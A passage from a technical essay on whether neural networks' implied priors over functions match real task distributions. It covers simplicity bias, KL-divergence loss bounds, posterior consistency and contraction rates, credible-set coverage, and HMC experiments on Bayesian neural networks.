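These tests cover a few consequences of q(f), but for a small enough problem, one can estimate q(f) itself. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returned a label of 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 labels, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, such strings. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and could express almost all of these functions. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

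Under a uniform prior over functions, the chance that ten billion draws would produce even one function twice is about 10⁻¹⁹. The network produced some functions over and over again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

1 / (r · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89r),

which gives about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.011% for the hundredth. Different distributions over the weights hardly changed the curve. If it continues in the same way to the rarest functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can check only the first ten of those.

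The common functions were simple ones. True Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the researchers measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which counts the new patterns that turn up as one reads through the string of labels and is related to the compression used in zip files. With K(f) for this estimate, they found that the probabilities obeyed a bound from algorithmic information theory:

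q(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The reason for such a bound is that a probable function has a short description. One can describe f by first describing the network and the distribution of its weights, which takes a fixed number of bits, and then giving a code for f of about log₂(1/q(f)) bits. A function with no short description therefore can't be probable. The converse doesn't follow, and Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the theory does not prove that a network is biased at all, only that any bias takes this form.

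Part of the effect is a preference for lopsided functions, which give most inputs the same label. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) classifies functions by the share of inputs that they label 1. Few functions give almost every input the same label and a great many are evenly split, so a lopsided function is, on average, more probable than a balanced one. The learner in the earlier example, who gave equal probability to every possible number of ones, had the same preference. In the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens it, which is consistent with the near-constant functions that Tran and colleagues saw in deep networks.

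### Weakening the bias

These counts do not show whether the preference for simple functions is what makes networks generalise. In ReLU networks, this preference hardly changes with the scale of the weights, so rescaling them cannot remove it to test its effect. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) instead uses deep networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function. In these networks, raising the scale σ_w of the Gaussian weight prior gradually weakens the preference for simple functions.

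They used the same 128 inputs and a network with 10 layers of 40 units. For each of several values of σ_w between 1 and 8, they estimated q(f) from 100 million draws of the weights. They then trained networks to zero error on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The training half is consistent with 2⁶⁴ functions, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 1 generalised well and networks with σ_w = 8 did much worse, but both did badly on very complex targets.

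Even with σ_w = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the prior makes each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This is not enough to make simple functions more probable in total, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. Suppose q(f) is proportional to 2^(−0.8K). A function with complexity 20 is then about 10²⁴ times as probable as one with complexity 120. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions with complexity 120, so together they are about a million times as probable as those with complexity 20. If q(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this for σ_w = 1.

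Gelada and Buckman's test compares f* with one bad function at a time. The σ_w = 8 prior passes this test by an enormous margin, but its networks generalise badly.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the surplus of complex functions. The researchers discarded every learned function above a complexity limit, and raised the limit step by step. Each learner did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of the learner that picked at random grew in proportion, while the error of the σ_w = 1 network, whose prior gives complex functions little weight, hardly changed.

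A larger σ_w might also hurt by making the network harder to train. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 times. For each level of complexity, they multiplied this probability for the best few functions by the prior probability of that level, which gave a predicted distribution for the complexity of the learned function. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for both values of σ_w, and for several targets and training set sizes.

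The evidence from images is less direct, because the datasets are too large for anyone to count functions or compute the likelihoods. The argument for images therefore relies on their similarity to the small problem. On 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, test error rose with σ_w and with depth, and random networks with larger σ_w produced more complex labellings of the digits. When the researchers corrupted 25% or 50% of the digits' labels, the advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank.

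In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees objects that nobody uses a network with seven binary inputs, and says the title should have been restricted to that case. The authors compare their model to the Ising model in physics, which leaves out most of what real magnets are made of but still explains magnetism. They also added a test with 128 binary inputs. An ordinary network again generalised on simple targets and failed on complex ones, while networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all. The reply makes a convincing case that overfitting can be studied in a small network, since one with 2⁶⁴ ways to fit its data has ample room to overfit. But it doesn't show that simplicity is the main thing a modern image network's prior gets right.

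### Whether training does the work

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) tests something close to Gelada and Buckman's suspicion that networks predict well only because training misses the exact posterior. For a range of architectures and datasets, it estimates how often stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps on batches of examples) ends at each function that fits the data. It compares this with the Bayesian posterior, the probability that random weights compute that function given that they fit the data. The two were strongly correlated, and the posterior itself strongly favoured functions with low error.

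This evidence is weakened by the fact that the posterior probabilities are estimated with Gaussian processes. But other work that avoids gradient descent supports the same conclusion. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examines networks with random weights and finds that common architectures favour functions that vary slowly with the input. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives guarantees for networks drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, including data with some wrong labels.

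Training still matters. Mingard and colleagues find smaller differences between the two distributions that depend on how training is tuned, and *Deep lifts* cites a matrix problem in which gradient methods can beat random sampling. Mingard and colleagues also accept that training probably adds feature learning, which may explain why networks outperform other methods on large datasets. But the main result is enough to answer the question about priors, because if random weights that fit the data mostly generalise, the prior favours functions that generalise even before training adds anything.

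### Networks without the bias

Not all neural networks have priors that favour simple functions, as Yang and Salman (2019) showed in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, before the 2020 dispute began. They studied infinitely wide networks, whose induced priors are Gaussian processes, with inputs of −1 or 1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products like x₁, x₂x₅ or x₁x₃x₄, each multiplied by a coefficient. They measured a product's complexity by its number of factors. Under these networks' priors, the coefficients are independent and random, and the variance of each depends only on the number of factors in its product.

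With ReLU units, the simplest products get most of the variance, so a typical random function is simple. With sigmoid-like units, increasing the network depth and weight scale can make this preference arbitrarily weak. In the extreme case, every product gets the same variance and the prior is white noise. With seven inputs, the eight products that involve at most one input, out of 128, then hold only about 6% of the variance. A learner with this prior learns nothing about unseen inputs, as Gelada and Buckman feared.

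Mingard and colleagues based their experiments on this objection. They describe the σ_w = 8 network as somewhat artificial, but it may be less artificial than that suggests. In the theory of these networks, the standard deviation of each weight is σ_w divided by the square root of the width. Giving every weight a variance of 1, which Foong and colleagues say is common, therefore sets σ_w ≈ 6.3 in the hidden layers of a tanh network with 40 units per layer. This common choice can produce a prior with a much weaker bias towards simple functions. Whether ordinary priors favour simple functions depends on the activation function, the depth and the scaling, and the evidence that they do is strongest for ReLU networks.

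A strong bias can also favour the wrong functions. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies parity functions, which label an input by whether the number of ones among certain positions is odd. Changing any one of those positions changes the label, so no simpler function approximates a parity function well. The paper cites a finding that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are so strongly biased towards simple functions that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

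### From simple functions to correct ones

Wilson claimed that good solutions have more prior mass than bad ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such explanations are either tautological or ill-defined, because whether a function generalises well depends on the target as well as the training data. For example, the function 0000 is a good solution if the target is 0000 but a bad one if the target is 0001. The paper instead discusses simplicity, which one can measure from the network's prior without knowing the target.

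That makes the claim testable, but it doesn't explain why a simple function should be more likely to be right. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that nobody has explained this. Classical learning theory's theorem about simplicity concerns whole classes of functions. If a learner chooses from a class with little capacity to fit arbitrary labels, the chosen function's error on the training data is probably close to its true error, even if every function in the class is complicated. The newer explanations say that a network picks a simple function from a class that can fit anything, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of method.

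They add that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. This objection applies to the Boolean experiments, because the Lempel–Ziv measure depends on the order of the 128 inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues can reply that a function's probability also correlates with other measures, such as the length of its shortest logical formula. This makes the finding about networks more robust, but it does not show that the target functions people care about are simple by the same measures.

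The 2025 paper's explanation combines a prior that favours simple functions with data that have simple structure. The Boolean experiments support the first part. For the second, Mingard and colleagues cite work suggesting that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are fairly simple, and suggest that the success of networks in science reflects something deep about nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that one cannot infer that the world is simple from the success of machine learning and then use that simplicity to explain the success. They think it more promising to study how people collect and organise data, or to make the simplicity assumption separately for each domain. In the earlier notation, this means asking about Pr(f | C) for a stated population of tasks C.

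### A preference of the wrong strength

Together, the experiments refute the strict version of Gelada and Buckman's speculation for ReLU networks and for suitably scaled tanh networks. They provide much less evidence about uncertainty, because a prior can favour functions that generalise but still give them too much or too little probability.

Suppose two functions, with complexities 20 and 25, fit the data but disagree at a new input. A prior proportional to 2^(−K), where K is complexity, favours the simpler one by 32 to 1, so the learner is 97% sure of its answer. If the simpler function is right in three out of four such cases, the learner has chosen the better answer, but it is wrong 25% of the time when it expects to be wrong 3% of the time. This prior would look successful in an experiment that records only errors. The Boolean experiments record errors and complexities but do not compare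 the learner's confidence with how often it is right.

They do suggest one way to look for a mismatch. If targets really came from q(f), then, given the data, the target and a function drawn from the posterior would have the same distribution, so the drawn function would be simpler than the target as often as it was more complex. For the three targets that Mingard and colleagues examined in detail, the function that the σ_w = 1 network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network typically learned more complex functions. The researchers chose those targets, so the result does not describe any real population of tasks, but it does show that two priors can both favour simple functions and still err in opposite directions.

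Wilson and Izmailov write that every model is misspecified, and that a Bayesian neural network's prior probably puts far too much of its mass on solutions unsuited to the datasets people usually consider.

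## What the substitution costs and when data repair it

If tasks come from Pr(f), a learner who starts from q(f) makes worse predictions on average, and we can calculate how much worse. Enough data will make up for a poor prior over functions only under certain conditions, and even then the amount needed can be impractical.

### The price in bits

Log loss scores a forecast by the probability it assigned to the label that occurred. If that probability was p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 6.6 bits for p = 1%. On average, no forecaster can do better than one who uses the true probabilities.

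Suppose two learners use the same likelihood and predict the labels y₁, …, yₙ one at a time, at inputs fixed in advance. One starts from Pr and the other from q. Each learner's probability for the whole sequence is the product of its successive predictions, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

log₂ [Pr(y₁, …, yₙ) / q(y₁, …, yₙ)] = Σ log₂ [Pr(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)], over t = 1, …, n.

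Each term on the right is the loss of the learner with prior q on one label, minus the loss of the learner with prior Pr. If we average over label sequences that come from Pr, we get the expected total excess loss:

KL(Prₙ, qₙ) = Σ Pr(y₁, …, yₙ) log₂ [Pr(y₁, …, yₙ) / q(y₁, …, yₙ)], over all label sequences.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over label sequences. It is zero if they are identical, and infinite if q gives probability zero to a sequence that can occur. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) measures prediction by expected log loss because this identity makes that loss easy to study.

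The same chain rule puts a limit on the price:

KL(Pr(f), q(f)) = KL(Prₙ, qₙ) + E[KL(Pr(f | D), q(f | D))].

Both sides equal the divergence between the learners' joint distributions over functions and labels. If we reveal the function first, the labels add no divergence, because the learners share a likelihood. If we reveal the labels first, the divergence between the posteriors remains. The expected excess loss therefore never exceeds KL(Pr(f), q(f)), however many labels the learners see.

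In the four-input example, let Pr be the prior that favours constant functions and q the uniform one. The divergence is

2 · (1/4) · log₂(16/4) + 14 · (1/28) · log₂(16/28) ≈ 0.60 bits.

The chain rule divides this loss among the labels. The label at a adds nothing, because both learners give it even odds. The labels at b, c and d add expected losses of about 0.14, 0.20 and 0.26 bits. After three labels, the learner with the uniform prior has lost 0.34 bits on average, and the other 0.26 remain as a difference between the posteriors. The total loss also depends on which prior is the true one, and is 0.46 bits if tasks come from the uniform distribution and the learner expects constant functions.

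### How a small total can hide a large error

When the divergence between the true and assumed priors is finite, the average loss per label must shrink as labels accumulate. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) includes this effect in a general error bound, as that divergence divided by the number of predictions.

A small average loss can include a serious mistake. Suppose a clinic's working prior loses a total of 6.6 bits over 10,000 photographs of moles, or less than a thousandth of a bit per photograph. That total could come from 10,000 negligible errors, or from a single photograph whose diagnosis is certain under the true prior but has a probability of 1% under the working prior.

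The divergence also averages over tasks. Suppose one task in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and q gives that kind a probability of one in a million. If the priors agree on everything else, the divergence is only 0.0085 bits per task. But a learner who meets one of the unusual tasks starts with odds against it about a thousand times too high. Someone who cares most about rare cases, as a doctor might, learns little from a small divergence.

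The bound also applies only to labels that the learner predicts and then sees. After three labels in the four-input example, the largest single loss from the substitution is still to come, and a learner that never sees the label at d never finds out about it. For inputs unlike the training data, all the remaining divergence may matter.

### A bound for a single function

We can also bound the loss without supposing that tasks come from any distribution. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) states the standard result, which holds for every sequence of labels and every distribution γ over functions:

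total loss with prior q ≤ average total loss of functions drawn from γ + KL(γ, q).

If γ puts all its probability on the target f*, the divergence is log₂(1/q(f*)), so a learner with prior q loses at most that many bits more than someone who knew f* from the start. This bound depends only on the prior weight and not on the process that generates the data, which *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) remarks takes some time to absorb.

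For example, suppose there are a thousand inputs, two labels and no noise, and q gives f* a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The learner then loses at most 100 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most 100 times in a thousand predictions. Under the uniform prior, f* has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is 1,000 bits, the same as the loss from always giving each label a probability of 1/2.

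When functions take continuous values, any single function usually has prior probability zero and this bound is infinite. We can instead let γ be the prior restricted to functions close to f*. If those functions have total prior probability w, the divergence is log(1/w). A wider neighbourhood has a larger w, but its functions make larger errors. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², a function that is wrong by ε at an input loses ε²/(2σ²) there on average, using natural logarithms. Over n labels, the expected excess loss is therefore at most

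nε²/(2σ²) + ln(1/w(ε)),

where w(ε) is the prior probability of the functions that are within ε of f* everywhere. How much probability the prior puts near the target determines how soon it learns.

### When two priors come to agree

The classic theorem behind the claim that priors wash out is from 1962, by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives a full proof. In the notation used here, suppose that every event to which q gives probability zero also has probability zero under Pr. Mathematicians then call Pr absolutely continuous with respect to q. The events here can concern an infinite sequence of labels, such as the event that half of them are ones in the long run. Under this condition, with Pr-probability 1,

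dₙ = the largest difference between Pr(A | y₁, …, yₙ) and q(A | y₁, …, yₙ), over all future events A,

tends to zero as n grows. The two learners end up agreeing about the entire future.

The proof uses the ratio Pr(y₁, …, yₙ) / q(y₁, …, yₙ). Under the condition, this ratio converges to a positive, finite limit as n grows. Once the ratio is close to its limit, future labels can hardly change it, so the two learners must assign almost the same probabilities to those labels.

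In QuantEcon's example, two people watch the same coin, which has a 65% chance of landing heads. At the start, one gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the other 8/9. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about 0.01. Their forecasts of the whole future still differ by dₙ = 0.23, because a small difference in the estimated chance of heads can produce a large difference in the probability of an event that depends on very many tosses.

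*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) adds that, on its usual Bayesian reading, the merging theorem is only about a Bayesian's own beliefs. If Pr is a real frequency, as Gelada and Buckman suppose, the theorem is about the world, but nobody can check whether absolute continuity holds because nobody knows Pr.

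### Gaussian processes that never merge

For functions with infinitely many inputs, two very similar priors can violate the condition. Let Pr be a Gaussian process with kernel k, and let q have the kernel 1.21k, so that its functions are typically 10% larger. Suppose both learners see the function's exact values at a sequence of new inputs, and earlier values never completely determine the next.

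Rescaling a kernel changes the error bars but not the predicted mean, so both learners make the same point predictions. The error bars of the learner with prior q are always 10% too wide. The resulting loss is about 0.012 bits per value, so the total grows without limit as more values are observed.

If we subtract the prediction from each value and divide by the standard deviation that Pr gives that value, the average square of the results tends to 1 under Pr and to 1.21 under q. Each distribution therefore gives probability 1 to an event to which the other gives probability 0, so absolute continuity fails and the two are mutually singular. The learner with prior q never corrects its error bars, because q gives probability 1 to functions with the wrong scale.

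By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, stated in full in *Diffusion Generative Models in Infinite Dimensions* (2022), two Gaussian distributions over functions are either mutually singular or give zero probability to exactly the same events. The second case requires the squared relative differences between their variances to have a finite sum over infinitely many independent directions. A change of scale makes the same relative difference in every direction, so the sum is infinite and the distributions are mutually singular.

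Some changes to the prior are harmless when the input space has few dimensions but not when it has many. *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information in Gaussian Statistical Field Theory* (Schröfl and Floerchinger, 2023) studies random fields from physics in which a parameter called the mass sets how quickly correlations fade with distance. On a bounded region with the usual boundary conditions, the divergence between two fields with different masses is finite if space has fewer than four dimensions and infinite otherwise.

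Mutual singularity need not be serious. Few people would mind error bars that are 10% too wide, and the absolute error shrinks as the values get closer together. But the same argument applies to any factor, including the earlier one of 406,901, which makes the error bars about 640 times too wide.

### Learning the right function in the end

A less demanding requirement than accurate error bars is consistency, which means that the posterior concentrates around f* as data accumulate. Joseph Doob proved a general theorem about consistency in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. If different functions imply different distributions of the data, and the observations are independent draws from the distribution that f* implies, then the posterior is consistent for every f* in some set to which the prior gives probability 1.

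That last phrase weakens the guarantee, because the prior determines which functions are negligible. A prior that puts all its probability on one function satisfies the theorem but is wrong if any other function is the true one. Miller thinks this objection misses the point when the unknown has finitely many dimensions, since a sensible prior then leaves out only a set of zero volume. Miller accepts that the exceptional set can be very large in infinitely many dimensions, even if the prior seems well chosen.

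Doob's theorem applies to real tasks if Pr is absolutely continuous with respect to q, because the exceptional functions then have probability zero under Pr too. If Pr and q are mutually singular, Pr might put all its probability on the exceptions. It doesn't have to, since both learners find the function in the Gaussian process example above.

In 1963 David Freedman constructed an example in which the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converges to a different one. He later showed that combinations of a prior and a truth that lead to consistency are rare in a topological sense. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) argues that these results justify only the conclusion that a condition is missing. Doob's result may be all that a Bayesian requires, but anyone who wants consistency for a particular truth must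 restrict the prior.

Lorraine Schwartz found such a condition in 1965. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains that the prior must give positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth. A further condition ensures that data can distinguish the truth from distant alternatives. The loss bound for a single function shows why Kullback–Leibler divergence is the right measure of nearness. If a neighbourhood has prior probability w and its members lose at most ε more per label than the truth, the learner's average excess loss is at most ε + log(1/w)/n, which tends to ε as n grows.

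Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, show that a natural choice of prior over functions can lead to inconsistent estimates. Each subject has a list of yes-or-no characteristics and a response equal to a function f of those characteristics plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior mixes models, one for each k, in which f depends only on the first k characteristics and has a separate value for every combination of them. The estimates are consistent for every f if these values have standard Gaussian priors, but with flat priors "inconsistency is the rule".

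A small calculation suggests why. Suppose ten subjects have the same true mean and the flat prior has a density of 1 everywhere. The marginal likelihood of the ten responses is typically about one in a million under a model with one common value, but exactly 1 under a model with a separate value for every subject, since a Gaussian density integrates to 1 over its mean. The data therefore appear to favour treating every subject as unique by a million to one, a factor that grows with the number of subjects, and the learner ends up fitting the noise.

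In earlier work on functions with two possible responses, Diaconis and Freedman found that natural priors usually gave consistent estimates but sometimes did not, which seemed "quite mysterious" to them.

### The price of the wrong smoothness

A consistent posterior can still be too slow to be useful. The clearest results concern the Matérn process, a Gaussian process with a parameter a that sets the smoothness of its functions. Roughly, smoothness counts how many derivatives a function has. Suppose the target has smoothness b and d inputs, and the observations contain Gaussian noise. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, prove that the typical distance between the posterior's functions and f* then shrinks at least as fast as

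n^(−min(a, b)/(2a + d)).

This is the contraction rate. The best rate any method can guarantee for all such targets is n^(−b/(2b + d)), and the Matérn process achieves it only if a = b.

The formula comes from the amount of prior probability near f*. Up to constants, and for a target no smoother than the prior,

ln(1/w(ε)) ≤ ε^(−d/a) + ε^(−(2a + d − 2b)/b).

The first term measures how unlikely a random function is to stay within ε of zero, and it is larger for rough processes. The second measures how much less likely this becomes when zero is replaced by a target rougher than the process's own functions. The posterior can reach a distance ε from the target when these terms are about nε², the amount of evidence in the data. Setting the first term equal to nε² gives ε = n^(−a/(2a + d)), and doing the same with the second gives n^(−b/(2a + d)). The slower of the two determines the overall rate,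 which is why the formula contains a minimum.

The following figures are for a target with one input and b = 1, with constant factors left out.

| Prior | Rate | After a million observations |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, a = 1/2 | n^(−1/4) | 0.03 |
| Matérn, a = 1 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
| Matérn, a = 3 | n^(−1/7) | 0.14 |
| Squared exponential | (ln n)^(−1/4) | 0.52 |

With a = 3, reaching 0.01 would take 10¹⁴ observations, a hundred million times as many as with a = 1. The data eventually correct for the wrong prior, but nobody will collect that many observations.

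The last row is for the kernel exp(−(t − t′)²), which the signal example used and many people choose by default. Its functions have infinitely many derivatives. The posterior is still consistent for every continuous target, but van der Vaart and van Zanten call its performance on targets of limited smoothness "disastrous". A trillion observations would only reduce 0.52 to 0.44. But if the target is as smooth as the kernel's own functions, the rate is close to n^(−1/2), nearly as good as for a function with only a few adjustable numbers.

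These theorems give upper bounds on the error. *Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (2008) shows that, for several such priors, the true rates are no better than these bounds, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Van der Vaart and van Zanten also prove that with the squared exponential kernel, the error does shrink at only a logarithmic rate for a large class of targets.

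When the prior is too rough, as with a = 1/2, the rate stays at n^(−1/4) however smooth the target is. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, found the same for a prior based on Brownian motion, whose paths are equally rough. They explain that the data cannot smooth out the roughness of the prior's functions. In the table, however, the prior with a = 1/2 does much better than the one with a = 3.

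### Error bars that miss the target

Gelada and Buckman care more about whether the learner's stated uncertainty is right than about the size of its errors. A 95% credible set is a set of functions with 95% of the posterior probability. Its coverage is the proportion of repeated datasets, all generated from the same f*, for which the set contains f*. If targets were drawn from q, coverage would average 95% over those targets, but coverage for a particular target can be very different from 95%.

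In a first example, a single number has a true value of 0.5. The prior is a Gaussian around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and someone measures the number with an error of standard deviation 0.1. The posterior mean is half the measurement, so it is usually near 0.25. The 95% interval extends 0.14 either side and contains 0.5 in only about 1% of repetitions. More data can repair most of the damage from the prior in this case, because a measurement ten times as precise raises the coverage to 92%.

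When the unknown is a function, data may never fully correct the prior. We can write a function as an infinite list of such numbers, one for each pattern from the broadest to the finest. A prior that is too smooth has standard deviations much too small for the fine patterns. More data correct its effect on the broad patterns, but however many observations there are, they are too weak to do so for some of the finer ones.

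*Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors* (2011) works out the consequences for functions observed indirectly and with noise. If the prior is too smooth for the target, the coverage of credible sets can fall to zero as data accumulate, because the sets are in the wrong place and too small. If the prior is too rough, coverage tends to 1, and the sets are larger than necessary but of the right order of magnitude. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) finds the same contrast in related problems.

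The problem occurs even when a function is observed directly in white noise, arguably the simplest case. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) notes that Cox in 1993 and Freedman in 1999 found inadequate coverage there. These results support Gelada and Buckman's complaint more directly than any example with a uniform prior. The over-smooth prior favours functions that generalise, and its predictions converge to the target, yet its 95% credible sets may almost never contain the target. The results also give a practitioner who is unsure of the smoothness a reason to prefer a prior that is somewhat too rough.

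### Priors that adapt

The contraction formula seems to require knowledge of b, which is a property of the unknown target. A learner can instead spread the prior over several possibilities and update their weights from the data. The bound for a single function shows that this loses little. If a learner doesn't know the scale of a Gaussian process but gives equal probability to a hundred candidates, one of which is right, it loses at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, compared with someone who knew the scale. A learner who fixes a scale that is 10% too large loses about 12 bits for every thousand exact values.

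The same idea repairs the squared exponential prior. Van der Vaart and van Zanten replace f(x) with f(Ax), where A is a random scaling factor. A large A squeezes the bends of a smooth function together, so it can approximate a rough one. If Aᵈ has a Gamma distribution, the posterior contracts at the optimal rate for targets of any smoothness b > 0. The learner doesn't need to know b, since the posterior for A adjusts to it.

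Neural networks can adapt through their width. Most earlier guarantees of near-optimal rates for network priors used a prior that changed with the number of observations, for example by making the network larger. Such a prior cannot approximate Pr(f), which does not depend on the number of observations. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel, 2026) removes this dependence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Its prior first draws the number of hidden units, k, for example with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and then draws the weights. The prior does not use the number of observations, the target's smoothness or a bound on the target's size.

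The proof again counts prior probability near the target. For smoothness b of at most 1, some network with k units comes within about k^(−b/d) of f*, so an accuracy of ε takes about ε^(−d/b) units. The random weights also have to land close enough to those of the good network. Each weight adds a cost of order ln(1/ε), so the total is about ε^(−d/b) ln(1/ε). Equating this with nε² gives an error of order

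(ln n / n)^(b/(2b + d)).

This rate is the best possible except for the logarithmic factor. For b = 1, one input and a million observations, it gives 0.024, compared with 0.01 for the Matérn prior with exactly the right smoothness and 0.14 for the one with a = 3.

Several kinds of weight distribution satisfy the conditions, including uniform, Gaussian and heavy-tailed ones. But for Gaussians, the variance of the output weights grows with the width, as k^(3/d), whereas the usual scaling divides it by the width. Nguyen and colleagues note that even a constant variance of 1 would fail their condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the usual priors. They could still adapt well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

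Their simulations suggest that the remaining choices matter little. They used two targets with sharp notches, one with b = 1/2 and one with b = 1, and from 64 to 4,096 observations. With 4,096 observations, the Gaussian version had a mean squared error of 0.0060 for b = 1/2 and 0.0041 for b = 1. Changing to uniform or heavy-tailed weights raised these errors by at most about 20%, and changing the distribution of the width altered them by less than 10%. If several reasonable priors predict almost equally well, an arbitrary choice among them does less damage than it might seem to.

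The guarantee applies only to a fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1 and so gives the data less influence than Bayes' rule does. The bound on squared error also holds only when extreme values of the random functions are cut off at a level estimated from the data.

The theorem does not guarantee coverage. In the example fits that Nguyen and colleagues show, the target drops to zero at a notch in the middle, and none of the 95% intervals there contains zero. The estimated function was close to the target overall, but the learner was overconfident where the target is least smooth.

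Adapting to smoothness also helps little when functions have many inputs. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so for b = 1 the best possible rate is n^(−1/3074), which falls only from 1 to 0.996 after a million photographs. Real networks learn to classify these photographs from 50,000 examples, so the functions that solve such tasks must have far more structure than smoothness, and a useful prior has to favour that structure.

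## Experiments that change the prior and measure the predictions

In theory, a badly chosen prior can barely worsen a learner's predictions or keep them wrong forever, depending on the target. Experiments can measure the effect in real networks by changing only the weight prior and comparing the predictions. This works only if the posterior samples are accurate enough that we can attribute the differences to the prior.

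In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior with unusual care. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior density, and records its position at intervals. An accept-or-reject step corrects the numerical errors, so a long enough run gives draws from the exact posterior. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each draw took about 70,000 passes through the training images. The main run of 720 draws needed as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, and ran on 512 specialised chips.

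### Accuracy and calibration on ordinary test data

In the first comparison, the researchers gave every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and varied the variance. They used one chain (one continuous run of the sampler) of 40 draws for each setting. Besides the CIFAR-10 network, they tested one that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. On both datasets, accuracy stayed high over a wide range of variances. A very small variance reduced accuracy more than a very large one did, but every setting they tried beat ordinary training of the same network.

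They also changed the shape of the prior for the IMDB network, with 80 draws from one chain for each shape.

| Weight prior | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log-likelihood per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.866 | 0.029 | −0.311 |
| Mixture of two Gaussians | 0.863 | 0.025 | −0.317 |
| Logistic | 0.869 | 0.024 | −0.304 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. The best and worst priors differ in log loss by only about 0.02 bits per review. With one chain per prior and no error bars, even the order of the three could be due to chance.

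But the three priors are very similar. All are centred at zero, treat the weights as independent and have variances of the same order, so the comparison gives little evidence about priors that differ more. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions much more than the weight prior does. That agrees with the earlier result for untrained convolutional networks, but these experiments did not vary the architecture, so they did not measure its effect.

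They suggest that the stability arises because, when the prior variance is large, a typical network drawn from the prior gives one label a probability near 1 at almost every input. Such a network can still fit the training labels, so networks drawn from the posterior are just as confident. Raising the variance further changes little, because the probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. The average of the networks' predictions can still be well calibrated. If seven of ten networks are certain that a photograph shows a cat and three are certain that it shows a dog, the average gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the HMC draws did switch between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and near 0.

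In a small check from 2026, Arnstad and colleagues also found that replacing the Dirichlet part of their prior with a simpler Beta version gave nearly indistinguishable predictions, except for one version of the prior with 100 training examples.

### Whether the chains covered the posterior

These comparisons are evidence about priors only if HMC reached the posterior. In the blog post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq doubts that it did. The dispute is about the diagnostic R̂, which compares the variation in the pooled draws from several chains with the variation within each chain. A value near 1 means that draws from a single chain vary about as much as the pooled draws. R̂ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large.

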